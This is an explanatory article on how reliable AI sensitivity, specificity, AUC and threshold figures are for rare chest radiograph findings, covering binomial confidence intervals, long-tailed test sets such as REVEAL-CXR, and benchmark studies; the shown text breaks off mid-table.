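# How reliable are AI performance figures for rare findings on radiographs?

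## Findings, labels and counts in a radiograph test set

A radiograph is a still X-ray image. One chest radiograph can show several abnormalities, such as fluid around a lung, an enlarged heart, a broken rib, or a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists call each abnormality a finding, and the word also covers visible objects such as a pacemaker or a feeding tube. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read radiographs usually check for a fixed list of findings, and the people who test them often publish a separate performance figure for each finding.

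AI performance figures for different findings can be based on very different amounts of evidence. A test set of 1,000 radiographs might include 300 enlarged hearts and four pneumothoraces. The results table would still give a percentage for each finding, to the same number of decimal places.

### From images to a two-by-two table

The AI is tested on radiographs that were not in its training data. Each radiograph needs a label for every finding on the list, recording whether that finding is present or absent. Testing twelve findings on 1,000 radiographs therefore takes 12,000 labels and amounts to twelve tests on the same images, one for each finding.

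The reference standard is the set of labels that testers treat as correct. These labels may come from a panel of radiologists, a CT scan of the same patient or, much more cheaply, software that searches the text of the original radiology report. Stanford's CheXpert collection of 224,316 chest radiographs got most of its labels from report text. According to AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI*, a rule-based program marked each report positive, negative or uncertain for 14 observations. Someone then has to decide how to count the uncertain labels. Even radiologists disagree when they look at the same image.

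Dedicated AI systems typically give each finding a score and report it as present if the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer. A multimodal large language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts images as well as text, can answer yes or no directly. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for yes-or-no answers about three findings, using a separate set of images for each. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, used one set of 4,813 radiographs to test detection of four kinds of tube and catheter.

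Each radiograph falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the AI's answer. In an invented example, four of 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax and the AI flags 53.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI flags it | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| AI does not flag it | 1 | 946 | 947 |
| Total | 4 | 996 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (radiographs that have the finding according to the reference standard) that the AI flags, here 3/4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of radiographs without the finding that the AI leaves unflagged, here 946/996, or 95.0%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged radiographs that have the finding, here 3/53, or 5.7%. It is calculated from the top row of the table, while sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a column. Prevalence is the share of all the radiographs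 that have the finding, here 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the four radiographs in the left column, and specificity from the 996 in the middle column, so this test on 1,000 radiographs measures sensitivity on just four. If the AI had missed one more pneumothorax, its sensitivity would have been 50% instead of 75%. If it had caught the one it missed, its sensitivity would have been 100%. One more false alarm would have lowered specificity by only about 0.1 percentage points. Adding 10,000 radiographs without a pneumothorax would make the estimate of specificity very precise, but sensitivity would still be three out of four.

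Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For sensitivity, the true value is what the AI would score on an unlimited supply of similar positive cases. One standard method gives an interval of roughly 93% to 96% for the specificity above and roughly 19% to 99% for the sensitivity.

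Overall accuracy hides the problem. The AI in the table is right on 949 of 1,000 radiographs, but a program that never flags anything would be right on 996, with perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Real systems can show a milder form of this pattern. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2, all since superseded, on more than 10,000 chest radiographs, and found high specificity with low sensitivity for every model. It concluded that the models might help to confirm a pneumothorax but that relying on them to rule one out would be unsafe, a distinction that a single accuracy figure would not have supported.

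PPV needs separate care because it changes with prevalence even when the AI does not change at all. The relation is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

An AI with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% has a PPV of about 6% at a prevalence of 0.4%, as the table shows. On a test set in which 20% of the radiographs show a pneumothorax, the same AI has a PPV of 79%. A PPV measured on a test set with deliberately added positive cases (a practice called enrichment) therefore does not apply to an ordinary hospital.

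### How many positive cases to expect

If testers take radiographs as they come, the expected number of positive cases is just the size of the test set times the prevalence.

| Prevalence | 200 radiographs | 1,000 radiographs | 5,000 radiographs | 20,000 radiographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
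| 20% | 40 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A test set of 1,000 radiographs is ample for a finding with 20% prevalence. For a finding with 0.1% prevalence, even 20,000 radiographs include only about twenty positive cases, and someone has to label all 20,000.

These are averages, and the count in any particular test set varies by chance. At 0.4% prevalence, about six in seven random samples of 1,000 radiographs will contain between two and seven positive cases. About one in 55 will contain none, which leaves sensitivity undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Two testers who follow the same protocol at the same hospital could easily get two pneumothoraces in one test set and seven in the other.

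Large counts are easiest to get for common findings. Haupt and colleagues built sets of 1,500 images each for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around them). Each set had 750 positive and 750 negative cases, enough to estimate both sensitivity and specificity reliably. Getting 750 positive cases of a finding with 0.4% prevalence would require a pool of nearly 190,000 radiographs.

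### The long tail

A few findings are very common on chest radiographs, and many more are uncommon. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution because a graph of the findings, sorted by frequency, has a long, low tail.

Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, built two training and testing collections around this pattern, from public archives with well over 100,000 images each. They searched the radiology reports for five additional rare findings, including pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) and pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest, around the heart and windpipe). They called classes with more than 1,000 training images "head" classes and those with fewer than 100 "tail" classes. Across the two collections, the largest class had about 53,000 training images and the smallest had seven. In one collection,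 the most common class was 6,491 times as frequent as the rarest.

Their main interest was in training, where the imbalance does obvious damage: a standard method learns the common classes and mostly ignores the rest. But the long tail limits testing as well. To compare classes on an equal footing, Holste and colleagues also set aside balanced test sets, and these had room for only 30 images per class. In the collection derived from MIMIC-CXR, one of the two archives, three tail classes made up 90 test images. The standard method scored 2.2% on them, and the best method 36.7%. In images, that is two correct out of 90 against 33. A gap of that size is hard to put down to chance. Many of the other comparisons are much closer, though, and for any single class one image more or less moves the score by more than three percentage points. (The methods are from 2022, so the scores themselves are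 of historical interest.)

### REVEAL-CXR: a test set that favors rare findings

Test set developers can search for radiographs with rare findings instead of taking radiographs as they come. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) did this for REVEAL-CXR, its first benchmark for multimodal language models. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, January 2026) describes the dataset, which has 200 chest radiograph studies and 12 labels. A study is one examination, possibly with more than one view.

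The test set was drawn from 13,735 studies, with their reports, from a US registry of deidentified examinations. One language model, GPT-4o, extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller one, Phi-4-Reasoning, mapped them onto the 12 labels. The team then sampled 1,000 studies to which the models had assigned at least one label, stratifying by the number of labels per study so that 700 had two or more. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked the suggested labels, with three assigned to each study.

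After this review, the labels had the following shares among the 1,000 sampled studies:

| Label | Share of sampled studies |
| --- | --- |
| Airspace opacity (air spaces filled with fluid, pus or blood) | 84.6% |
| Cardiomegaly | 46.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 45.5% |
| Interstitial opacity (thickening or scarring of the lung's supporting tissue) | 23.0% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 5.5% |
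| Lung nodule | 4.9% |
| Pleural thickening | 4.8% |
| Lung mass | 3.3% |
| Aneurysm | 2.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 1.8% |
| Hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | 1.7% |
| Lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 1.3% |

The long tail appears even with only 12 labels, all of which the RSNA committee chose as commonly encountered findings. At these percentages, a random 100 of these studies would contain, on average, about two pneumothoraces, two hiatal hernias and one case of lymphadenopathy.

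The team's selection method captured many more of the less common findings than random sampling would have. They first narrowed the pool to the 381 studies on which at least two of the three radiologists fully agreed with the suggested labels. From these they took all 123 that showed any of nine less common findings (everything in the table except airspace opacity, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion). They filled the remaining 77 places with the studies that had the most labels, then split the 200 studies at random into a public set and a holdout set of 100 each.

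Even so, hiatal hernia and lymphadenopathy appear in fewer than ten cases. A larger final set would not have helped, because the 181 agreed studies left out of it contained none of the nine less common findings. To get more hernia cases, the team would have needed radiologists to review more studies from the original pool. The random split also adds chance variation. If eight cases of a finding are divided at random between two halves, one half gets at least six of them more than a quarter of the time.

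Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not large, and defend it on the ground that rare conditions and complex cases are the most informative for evaluating models. Image for image that seems right, since sensitivity to hiatal hernia can be measured only on radiographs that show one. But the selection also affects the other measures. Every study has at least one of the 12 labels, so the set has no normal radiographs, and specificity for any finding is measured entirely on patients with something else wrong. For airspace opacity, the shortage is of radiographs without the finding. If its share in the final set is close to the 84.6% in the table, a half of 100 studies has only about 15 such radiographs, which makes specificity the less certain figure. PPV from such a mixture does not transfer to clinical practice.

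The RSNA keeps the holdout half private and uses it to evaluate models independently, which prevents developers from training on the answers. No model results on that half appear to be public yet. As of May 2026, the dataset paper was the only publication listed by RSNA Benchmarks, a community initiative linked to the society. RSNA Benchmarks had marked its model evaluation option "Coming Soon" in March, and in May it was still planning a broader, multi-center chest radiograph benchmark.

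When holdout scores appear, they will be imprecise for the rarest labels because there are so few cases. Either half can contain at most nine hiatal hernias. With nine, sensitivity can only be 0%, 11%, 22% and so on up to 100%, and two models that differ on one of those radiographs will look 11 points apart. With twenty cases the steps shrink to five points, which is still coarse. Twenty is not a sharp boundary, but many findings in many published test sets have fewer cases than that. What can anyone conclude about an AI's performance on a finding with fewer than about twenty cases in its test set?

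## Confidence intervals for sensitivity when positive cases are few

If an AI flags 18 of the 20 pneumothoraces in a test set, its observed sensitivity is 90%. The same AI might well have scored 80% or 100% on another 20 pneumothoraces from the same hospitals. The more such scores vary around the true sensitivity, the weaker the 90% is as evidence.

### The binomial model

The standard calculation treats each positive case like a toss of a biased coin. The AI has a true sensitivity p, and it detects each new positive case with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The AI itself need not behave randomly. It may give the same answer every time it reads the same radiograph. The chance element is which patients happened to end up in the test set. Under this model, the probability of exactly k detections among n positive cases is

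P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. This is the binomial distribution.

With a true sensitivity of 90% and 20 positive cases, the AI has a 29% chance of detecting exactly 18. It has a 12% chance of detecting all 20, and a 13% chance of detecting 16 or fewer. Over many such test sets the observed sensitivity averages 90%, with a standard deviation of

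√(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to 6.7 percentage points here. Since n is under a square root, four times as many positive cases are needed to halve the scatter.

The model also assumes that the labels are correct, that the cases are a random sample of those the AI will be used on, and that the cases are independent (two radiographs of the same patient are not). Real test sets often violate these assumptions, usually in ways that add uncertainty, so the widths of the intervals below are best read as minimum widths.

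### Three ways to calculate the interval

The formula gives the probability of each score when p is known, but a tester knows the score and has to estimate p. The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson methods are three common ways to calculate a confidence interval for p from the score, and with 20 cases they give noticeably different intervals.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. It uses the observed sensitivity p̂ = k/n in place of p in the formula for the standard deviation, then goes 1.96 standard deviations either way, because a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has 95% of its probability within that distance of its mean:

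p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 18 out of 20 this is 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or 76.9% to 103.1%. No AI can detect 103% of pneumothoraces.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, also relies on the normal distribution, but it works out the standard deviation separately for each candidate value of p. It contains every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard deviations from the observed score. For a candidate of 69.9%, the standard deviation with 20 cases is 10.3 points, which puts the observed 90% exactly 1.96 standard deviations above it. For a candidate of 97.2%, the standard deviation is only 3.7 points, and 90% is 1.96 standard deviations below. Those two candidates are the ends of the interval. In general, with z = 1.96, the ends are

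[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval extends 20 percentage points below the observed sensitivity and 7 points above it. This asymmetry is sensible because the observed sensitivity is already close to the maximum of 100%.

Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal distribution. For an AI that detects 18 of 20 cases, the interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. If the true sensitivity were 68.3%, the AI would have only a 2.5% chance of detecting 18 or more of the 20 cases. If it were 98.8%, the AI would have only a 2.5% chance of detecting 18 or fewer. The ends have no simple formula, but statistical software finds them instantly.

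| Method | Interval for 18 of 20 | Interval for 20 of 20 | Coverage at a true sensitivity of 90%, 20 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% | 95.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% | 98.9% |

### Why the Wald interval fails

The last column of the table shows coverage, the share of repeated test sets in which the interval contains the true sensitivity, which should be about 95%. With 20 cases there are only 21 possible scores, so coverage can be checked by going through each one. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the Wald intervals for scores of 14 to 19 all contain 90%. The interval for a score of 20 does not, because 1 − p̂ is zero, which makes the standard deviation zero and shrinks the interval to the single point 100%. A perfect score occurs in 12.2% of test sets. Scores of 13 or below,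 for which the interval lies entirely below 90%, occur in another 0.2%, so coverage is 87.6%.

The method therefore performs worst when the AI's measured sensitivity is highest. If a test includes only two positive cases and the AI detects both, its sensitivity is 100% and the method gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which looks like certainty.

Adding positive cases improves the Wald interval's coverage less than one might expect, and not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage for many combinations of n and p. The method treats successes and failures alike, so their results for a 20% proportion also apply to a sensitivity of 80%. At that sensitivity, coverage is 94.6% with 30 cases and 92.8% with 98. With 100 cases, coverage is 95.2% at a true sensitivity of 89.4% but 91.1% at 89.3%. Coverage jumps because the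 number of detected cases must be a whole number. A tiny change in the true sensitivity can put it outside the interval for one possible count, and coverage then falls by the full probability of that count.

Textbooks usually advise using the Wald interval only when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or 10 in stricter books. For a sensitivity of 90%, that means at least 50 or 100 positive cases. Brown and colleagues showed that, however many positive cases there are, some values of the true sensitivity satisfy the rule of 5 but still give the interval a coverage of 87.5% or less. For the rule of 10, the corresponding coverage is 92.6% or less.

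Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of each method over all possible values of p, from 0 to 1, giving each value equal weight:

| Number of cases | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
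| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The same problem has since been found in tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks and found that the Wald interval had 92.5% coverage at 100 questions, close to the 92.2% in the table. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They also calculated Wald intervals for a real benchmark of 20 questions on using software tools. Some extended past 100% and others had zero width.

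### Wilson or Clopper-Pearson

The choice between the other two methods is more a matter of preference. The Clopper-Pearson interval never has coverage below 95%, whatever the true sensitivity, but it is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues called it "wastefully conservative" and recommended the Wilson interval for 40 cases or fewer. They considered the Jeffreys interval just as good. This Bayesian method starts from a neutral prior distribution for p and updates it with the data. For 18 of 20, it gives 71.6% to 97.9%. Bowyer and colleagues likewise recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. For calculations by hand, Agresti and Coull suggest adding two successes and two failures to the data, then using the Wald formula. This turns 18 of 20 into 20 of 24 and gives 68.4% to 98.2%.

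The coverage of 95% Wilson intervals can drop well below 95% when the true sensitivity is very close to 100%, which is where developers hope their systems are. For ten cases, Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.5%, at a true sensitivity of 98.2%. An AI with that sensitivity detects all ten cases about 83% of the time. If it misses one, the upper end of the interval falls just below the true value, so the AI looks slightly worse than it is. The affected range is narrow. With 20 cases, coverage falls below 90% over only 1% of possible sensitivities.

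For a safety claim, where overstating performance could harm patients, the guaranteed coverage of the Clopper-Pearson interval seems worth a few extra percentage points of width. In most other settings, Wilson is the better default. The number of cases matters more than the choice of interval, though. When an AI detects 18 of 20 positive cases, the Wilson interval is 27 percentage points wide and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 30, and both are far too wide to tell a good AI from a mediocre one.

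### A large test on medical imaging models

The results so far come from idealized coin tosses, apart from the one benchmark of 20 questions. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, January 2026) examines how interval methods behave with the outputs of real medical imaging models. The study used 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks (in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumor), with 19 trained models for each task, for a total of 456 combinations of model and task. The classification tasks included two findings from the CheXpert chest radiographs and a set of forearm radiographs, along with images of skin, eyes and the digestive tract.

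Measuring coverage requires knowing a model's true performance, which nobody knows for a real model. The team therefore fitted a smooth distribution to each classification model's output scores on each task and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew 10,000 synthetic test sets from it at each of several sizes between 10 and 250 images, calculated an interval from each set, and counted how many of the intervals contained the true value. For a few measures they went up to 5,000 images, with fewer draws. They did the same for the segmentation tasks, using each model's score per image.

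One study compared Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals for accuracy with three versions of the bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. With ten images, the Wilson interval had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the simplest bootstrap (the percentile method) and 88% for the more elaborate BCa version. Wald did poorly, and Clopper-Pearson covered more than 95% throughout, as theory predicts. Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap mattered only up to about 25 images.

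For small samples, then, their results favor Wilson for any measure that is a simple proportion. They also warn against accepting a software default without checking it. The popular Python library SciPy uses BCa unless the user chooses otherwise, and in this study no method was best in every setting. (Measures such as AUC are not simple proportions and need a bootstrap or a special formula.)

Confidence intervals from small samples were wide whichever method was used. With ten images, the median interval for the classification tasks was about 50 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points typically took about 250 images.

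André and colleagues applied the binomial methods only to accuracy, so their study is indirect evidence about sensitivity. Because sensitivity is accuracy on the positive cases, their results for ten images are the relevant ones for a finding with ten positive cases, however large the whole test set is.

Their worst results came from imbalanced test sets. In one skin-lesion task, 98% of the images belonged to one class. With test sets of 50 images, the 95% percentile bootstrap intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 57% to 59% of the time for six of the models. These intervals fail for the same reason as the Wald interval. The models were right on about 98% of images, so close to 40% of the synthetic test sets contained no errors. Every resample of an error-free test set is also error-free, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

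Confidence intervals for balanced accuracy, which for two classes is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, did even worse on this task. For one model, the 95% interval contained the true value only 8% of the time. A set of 50 images from this task has, on average, one image from the rare class, and that image determines half of the balanced accuracy. The team lists class imbalance among the problems that "no method can fix".

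### Exact intervals from 2 to 200 cases

The next table gives Clopper-Pearson intervals for observed sensitivities of 90% and 100% across a range of test set sizes. An observed sensitivity of 90% is impossible with two or five cases.

| Positive cases | Detections for 90% | 95% interval | 95% interval for a perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | none | 15.8% to 100% |
| 5 | none | none | 47.8% to 100% |
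| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 30 | 27 | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.0% to 93.8% | 98.2% to 100% |

An AI that detects nine of the ten positive cases in a test could plausibly have a true sensitivity from just above 50% to nearly 100%. The row for 30 applies to the balanced test sets of Holste and colleagues, which have 30 images per class. With the 750 positive cases per finding that Haupt and colleagues collected, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

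The holdout half of REVEAL-CXR can contain at most nine hiatal hernias. Even with all nine, a model that detects eight would have a confidence interval for sensitivity of 51.8% to 99.7%, and a model that detects all nine would have an interval of 66.4% to 100%. The second interval lies almost entirely within the first.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

The lower end of the interval for a perfect score has a simple formula. An AI with true sensitivity p detects all n cases with probability p × p × ... × p, or p^n. The Clopper-Pearson lower end is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%. Solving p^n = 0.025 gives

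p = 0.025^(1/n).

If an AI detects both of two pneumothoraces, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is the square root of 0.025, about 16%. An AI that misses five out of six pneumothoraces would still detect both about once in 36 tries, and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would do so a quarter of the time. If the AI detects all of 20 cases, the lower end is 83%. If it misses one of the 20, the interval is 75.1% to 99.9%, so a single miss reduces the lower end by eight points.

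Medical researchers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which comes from drug safety. If none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Similarly, if an AI misses none of n positive cases, its miss rate is probably below 3/n and its sensitivity above 1 − 3/n. To derive the rule, let q be the miss rate and solve (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

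For a perfect score on 20 positive cases, the rule of three gives a lower limit of 85%, against 83% from the exact two-sided 95% interval. Most of the gap arises because the rule uses 0.05 where the exact interval uses 0.025, which allows for a 2.5% error at each end. Agresti and Coull give a two-sided version of the rule, which replaces 3/n with 3.69/n. After a perfect score, however, the upper limit is 100% and cannot be too low, so one can reasonably put the whole 5% at the lower end. The exact one-sided limit is then 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. Two papers could therefore report lower limits of 83% and 86% for the same perfect score and both be right, provided that each names its method.

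The shortcut works well above about 30 cases. With fewer cases, its lower limit for sensitivity becomes too low, reaching minus 50% with two cases. Since the exact formula needs only a pocket calculator, there is little reason to use the shortcut for rare findings, except to check a claim heard in a meeting.

### How far scores move by chance

With n positive cases, one case changes the observed sensitivity by 1/n, so a reader who knows n can check whether a published sensitivity corresponds to a whole number of cases. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), which examines AI classification of autism from brain imaging data, applies the same check to accuracies on a test set of 60 people. An accuracy of 95.0% corresponds to 57 correct answers, with a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3%, and one more error would lower the accuracy to 93.3%. No whole number out of 60 gives 84.0%, so a reported accuracy of 84.0%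 must come from a different denominator or from averaging several results.

With ten positive cases, each case the AI detects or misses changes its measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points, and the result can easily be several of these steps away from the true value. The next table shows the possible results for an AI with a true sensitivity of 80%.

| Detections out of 10 | Observed sensitivity | Probability | 95% exact interval |
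| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 10.7% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 26.8% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 30.2% | 44.4% to 97.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 20.1% | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| 6 | 60% | 8.8% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 50% or less | 3.3% | 18.7% to 81.3% (for 5) |

The most likely score is the true 80%, but it occurs in less than a third of test sets. The AI gets a perfect score in 11% of test sets and scores 60% or less in 12%. A hospital that saw a perfect score would probably be impressed, and one that saw 60% or less would probably look for another product, although both had tested the same AI. The intervals are much more reliable than the scores. Every interval in the table contains 80%, and the interval would miss it only if the AI found four or fewer of the positive cases, which happens in 0.6% of test sets.

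With 20 cases, the probability of a perfect score falls to 1.2%, and that of scoring 60% or less falls to 3.2%.

### Picking out the best and worst findings

AI systems for chest radiographs often report dozens of findings, and readers tend to look at the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a system covers 30 findings, each with ten positive cases and a true sensitivity of 80%, and the results are independent. On average, about three findings will score 100%, and three or four will score 60% or less. The chance of seeing at least one perfect score and at least one score of 60% or less is 95%. The chance that the lowest score is 50% or less is 63%.

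A developer might then react to this noise by announcing that the system never misses the three findings at the top and by starting to collect training data to improve results for the ones at the bottom. On a fresh test set, all of these findings would again average 80%, so results would seem to have worsened for the top findings and improved for the bottom ones, even if the system had not changed.

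Because findings on the same radiographs are not independent, the number of perfect scores varies more from one test set to another, though the expected number is still about three.

When a table reports sensitivity for several findings, those with the fewest positive cases tend to have both the highest and the lowest values. If the true sensitivity is 80% for every finding, one with five positive cases has a 33% chance of a measured sensitivity of 100%. That chance falls to about 1% with 20 cases and almost zero with 100. A measured sensitivity of 100% is therefore often due to having few positive cases.

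Confidence intervals only partly protect a reader who picks out extreme results, because the 95% coverage applies to each interval separately. Among 30 intervals with exactly 95% coverage, one or two will miss the true value on average, and extreme results are more likely to be among them. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted 5% error by the number of findings. With 30 findings, each interval needs about 99.8% coverage to give at least a 95% chance that all of them are right. The lower end of the interval for ten cases detected out of ten then drops from 69% to 49%, which is a fairer figure when a reader has singled out that score from 30 results.

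### Why "about twenty" is a convention

The confidence interval narrows gradually as positive cases are added, with no abrupt change at 20. When the observed sensitivity is 100%, the lower end of the exact interval is 82.4% with 19 cases, 83.2% with 20 and 83.9% with 21. The interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so precision improves quickly at first and then more slowly. At an observed sensitivity of 90%, going from 10 cases to 20 narrows the exact interval from 44 percentage points to 30, while going from 50 to 200 narrows it from 19 to 9.

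Other fields have also used 20 as a cutoff. In a 2014 explanation quoted in *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it marked death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as "Unreliable" because they have a relative standard error of 23% or more. For a count of deaths, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the count, so it falls gradually, from 22.9% for 19 deaths to 22.4% for 20, with no sudden change at this cutoff either. CDC has replaced these standards for data from 2023 onward, and it notes that its data systems have different criteria for reliability.

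The CDC rule does not transfer directly to sensitivity. An observed sensitivity of 90% from 20 cases has a relative standard error of about 7%, because a proportion near 100% varies less than a count of deaths. Twenty is still useful as a round number below which readers should check the interval before the score.

The number of positive cases needed depends on the claim being tested. If an AI detects only three of 15 pneumothoraces, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 4.3% to 48.1%, so 15 cases are enough to reject a claim of 90% sensitivity. If it detects 14 of the 15, the interval is 68.1% to 99.8%, which is compatible with a sensitivity of 90% but also with one of 70%.

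## Thresholds, AUC and average precision with few positive cases

The intervals for sensitivity in the last section treat the AI's threshold as fixed. Developers usually choose the threshold by looking at how the AI scores known positive cases, so if there are only a few of these, the threshold depends heavily on chance. This chance variation also affects specificity, even if thousands of radiographs without the finding are available to measure it. AUC and average precision need no threshold, but both depend on where the positive cases rank among the others, so they are also unstable when there are few positive cases.

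### Setting a threshold from a handful of cases

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to detect at least 95% of pneumothoraces. The developer runs it on labeled radiographs and lowers the threshold until enough of the positive cases score above it. The AI can miss five of 100 positive cases or one of 20, but with 19 or fewer it can't miss any, because 18 of 19 is only 94.7%. The threshold then has to sit just below the lowest-scoring positive case, so that single radiograph determines the measured specificity. If it shows a very faint pneumothorax, the threshold will be low and the AI will raise many false alarms, whereas its measured specificity would be much higher without that patient.

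A threshold that catches every positive case in a sample may still miss later ones. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among ten positive cases, the AI misses a new positive case only if it scores lower than all ten. Each of the eleven cases is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the expected sensitivity on new cases is 10/11, or 91%. The true sensitivity could easily be lower. A threshold with a true sensitivity of s lies below all ten scores with probability s^10, which is 5% when s is 74% and 60% when s is 95%. The chosen threshold therefore has a 5% chance of a true sensitivity below 74%, and a 60% chance of falling short of the intended 95%.

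The next table extends the calculation. The last column assumes a hypothetical AI with an AUC of 0.90. The AI's scores follow bell curves of equal width for radiographs with and without the finding, and its specificity is 57% at a true sensitivity of 95%. The number of negatives is unlimited, so all the variation comes from the positive cases.

| Positive cases | Misses allowed | Expected sensitivity on new cases | One-in-twenty chance of sensitivity below | Measured specificity: median (middle 90% of test sets) |
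| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 75.0% | 37% | 84% (38% to 98%) |
| 5 | 0 | 83.3% | 55% | 75% (31% to 95%) |
| 10 | 0 | 90.9% | 74% | 62% (22% to 88%) |
| 19 | 0 | 95.0% | 85% | 50% (17% to 78%) |
| 20 | 1 | 90.5% | 78% | 66% (39% to 85%) |
| 100 | 5 | 94.1% | 90% | 59% (45% to 71%) |

With ten positive cases, the same AI's "specificity at 95% sensitivity" could come out at 22% or 88%. With three or five positive cases, the estimate is usually too high because the threshold tends to be too strict. Expected sensitivity is lower with 20 positive cases than with 19, because 20 is the smallest number at which a 95% target allows a miss. Even with 100 positive cases, specificity is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

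When a developer chooses a threshold to produce a certain sensitivity on one set of cases, the sensitivity measured on that set is not evidence that the model will reach it on other cases, and only new positive cases can test whether it does.

### Ten models at 95% sensitivity

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) made specificity at 95% sensitivity their primary measure in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*. The 2026 version of the study compares ten published models on 466,135 radiographs in 12 datasets from six countries. Seven datasets are public benchmarks, and five come from institutions in China, Japan and Germany. The newest model dates from 2024, so the results describe widely used research models, not the best systems of late 2026.

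Specificity at 95% sensitivity shows how much reading an AI could save a hospital that needs to catch 95% of positive cases. The two best models, MAVL and MedKLIP, both reached 0.37 (intervals of about 0.30 to 0.44), though no model was best for every finding. Their PPVs at that threshold were 0.18 and 0.19, so about four in five flagged radiographs would be false alarms. For most models, specificity was lower on the institutional datasets than on the public ones, by 0.13 for MAVL and 0.09 for MedKLIP.

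These are averages over many findings, and most of the individual results have plenty of positive cases behind them. Some do not. Xu and colleagues included any combination of finding and dataset with at least one positive and one negative radiograph, and they list nine with between 3 and 21 positives:

| Finding | Dataset | Radiographs | Positive cases | Average prevalence across datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
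| Lung lesion | IU-Xray | 2,561 | 3 | 10.1% |
| Other pleural abnormality | CheXpert | 403 | 3 | 3.7% |
| Edema | Nagoya | 1,201 | 5 | 18.5% |
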